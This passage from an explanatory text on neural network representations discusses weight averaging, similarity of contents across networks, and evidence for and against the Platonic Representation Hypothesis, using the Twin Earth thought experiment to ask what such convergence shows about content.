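Engineers can also merge networks by averaging their weights, which creates a network that no single training run produced. If they trained the networks separately, they usually have to line up the units first. Let A be the small temperature network described earlier, whose output $y$ is the power needed to correct a room $x$ degrees too warm, and let B be a similar network with its units for warmth and cold in the opposite order.

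| Network | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | y at x = 3 | y at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6 | −1, 4 | 18 | 8 |
| B | −1, 6 | 1, 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Average without lining up | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after swapping B's units | 1, 7 | −1, 5 | 21 | 10 |

Averaging a unit for warmth with a unit for cold leaves a unit that responds to neither. Once network B's units are in the same order as network A's, the merged network gives answers halfway between theirs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, cite evidence that large networks of the same design can often be merged this way. Networks fine-tuned from one original usually don't need reordering, because their units have stayed in the same order. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged fine-tuned versions of one image classifier and reached a then-record 90.94% accuracy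 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

No training run selected the merged network's output weight of 7. On a historical theory, the network's states can still inherit the functions that the states of the two original networks had in common. But those states may not have represented the same thing. The twin networks trained on Earth and Twin Earth have identical weights, so averaging them leaves every weight unchanged. The resulting network has a history on both planets, so its "water" state might represent H2O, XYZ, either liquid, or neither. An internalist has no reason to think that the averaging changes the content.

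### When two contents are similar

We need a measure of similarity between contents before we can say how much content near-duplicate networks share, whether they are students, merged networks or rounded copies.

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in the space of a network's possible activations, and that concepts are similar if their positions are close. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that we can compare concepts across two networks this way only if their spaces have the same axes. Networks can have different numbers of units, and the fifth unit in one may have nothing to do with the fifth unit in another. We could match the axes by what they represent, for example by pairing two axes that both stand for brightness. But then we would need to know when two axes have the *same* content before we could say that any two concepts have similar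 content.

Churchland replied in 1998 that we should compare networks by the distances between points within each one. Suppose one network has two units and represents a cat at (0, 0), a dog at (3, 0) and a car at (0, 4). Another has three units and represents them at (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 4) and (1, 5, 1). In both, the cat is 3 from the dog and 4 from the car, and the dog is 5 from the car, so the points form the same triangle even though the axes differ. Churchland drew on experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, whose networks classified colors from differently coded inputs and ended up with similar patterns of distances.

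This answers the objection about axes, but we still have to know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. Here we know because both networks received the same cat, dog and car. An externalist can accept that, but an internalist would like to match the points without looking at what caused them.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) shows that two networks' vector spaces can sometimes be compared without first matching their contents. Its method, vec2vec, translates between text encoders, which are networks that turn a whole text into one vector, without any examples of the same text encoded by both. For one pair of encoders, the translated vector was closest to the vector for the right text 99% of the time. The right text's average rank was 1.19, compared with about 4,169 without translation. So Fodor and Lepore were wrong if they thought such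 a comparison was impossible. Still, a translator between the twin networks would pair each state with its exact counterpart, including the two "water" states, and an externalist would say that it had paired a state about H2O with one about XYZ.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, they come to represent data in the same way, even when one learns from images and another from text. They suggested that the networks are all approaching one statistical model of reality, which they called the platonic representation.

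Their main measure uses neighbors. Take $n$ images with their captions. For each pair $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ images whose vectors are closest to the image's vector in network A, and let $N_B(i)$ be the $k$ captions closest to its caption in network B. The score is the average overlap,

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If a dog's two nearest neighbors are a wolf and a cat in one network and a wolf and a bone in the other, the overlap for the dog is 1/2. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbors and 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

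They gave several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favors simple solutions. They also proved a result about an idealized world in which every event leaves exactly one image and one caption. Certain networks there learn vectors whose similarity equals, apart from a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

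where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that events $a$ and $b$ occur close together. Since images and captions follow the same events, both kinds of network learn the same similarities.

XYZ occurs with lakes, rain and thirst on Twin Earth exactly as often as H2O does on Earth, so networks on the two planets would learn the same similarities. Even perfect convergence would therefore capture only what the planets have in common.

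Several tests in 2026 also weakened the evidence for convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that wider and deeper networks can score higher on similarity measures by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs of images and captions and measured how much agreement remained. The correction lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and one measure based on all the distances from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbor measure stayed near 0.85.

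Measures based on nearest neighbors and measures based on distances can easily give different results. If we move the car in the three-unit network from (1, 5, 1) to (1, 9, 1), its distance from the cat doubles, but every item keeps the same nearest neighbor. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks match fairly well in which items are related, including in the shortest tree of links that connects all the items, but much less well in distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the links shared by such trees just join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the trees add little new evidence. They also think Gröger's correction may have removed a real trend, and they regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

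When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set of images and captions from 1,024 to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language networks, measured with ten nearest neighbors, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbor in both networks because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the nearest neighbor in the vision network may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbor in the language network may be a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language held steady when the number of neighbors grew with the collection, so the networks do share broad categories.

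These measures also don't distinguish networks that both represent something correctly from networks that make the same mistake. If two networks both respond to horses in bad light as they do to dogs, they agree perfectly on those images. *The Concept of Representation in ML* therefore concludes that agreement between models can't by itself establish what the models represent.

### Shared data or a shared world

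Networks may converge because they learn about the same world, or because they learn from the same texts and pictures. Koepke and colleagues think agreement about broad categories is to be expected when networks train on overlapping internet data. Training data are part of a network's history, so on the second explanation the networks' insides are similar because of their similar histories.

The existing evidence doesn't clearly show whether networks become similar because they share training data or because their data come from the same world. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes models that learned from the same data but started from different weights. Their predictions grew alike, then diverged, then slowly grew alike again, especially in larger models. Since these models shared both the data and the world, either could be the cause. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment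 in which the early layers of a network trained on one collection of photographs worked with the later layers of a network trained on another. That is better evidence for the shared world, although people with similar habits took and selected both sets of photographs. Training data do leave traces in a network's weights. Lässig's decoder could usually identify from the weights which of two sets of images a network had learned from.

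Researchers could make a cleaner comparison with invented worlds. They could draw a map of imaginary towns and have a program write reports of journeys between them. The program could then write a second set of reports about different journeys on the same map, and a third about a map with the same town names in different places. After training a separate network on each set, the researchers would measure how closely each pair of networks matches on which towns are neighbors.

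| What the two networks learned from | Agreement if shared texts explain it | Agreement if the shared world explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The same reports | high | high |
| Different reports about one map | low | high |
| Reports about different maps | low | low |

The reports would have to use the same grammar and vocabulary throughout, so that a shared language couldn't explain the differences. The researchers would also have to keep constant the other factors that Shi and colleagues list as able to affect agreement, including the amount of data, the type of network, its objective and the training procedure. They should give each network different initial weights, because subliminal learning shows how much a common starting point can matter.

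High agreement in the middle row would be good evidence that the world shapes networks in similar ways even when they learn from different texts. But the world could shape them only through what the reports contain, so the experiment couldn't show whether the twin networks' "water" states are about the same liquid.
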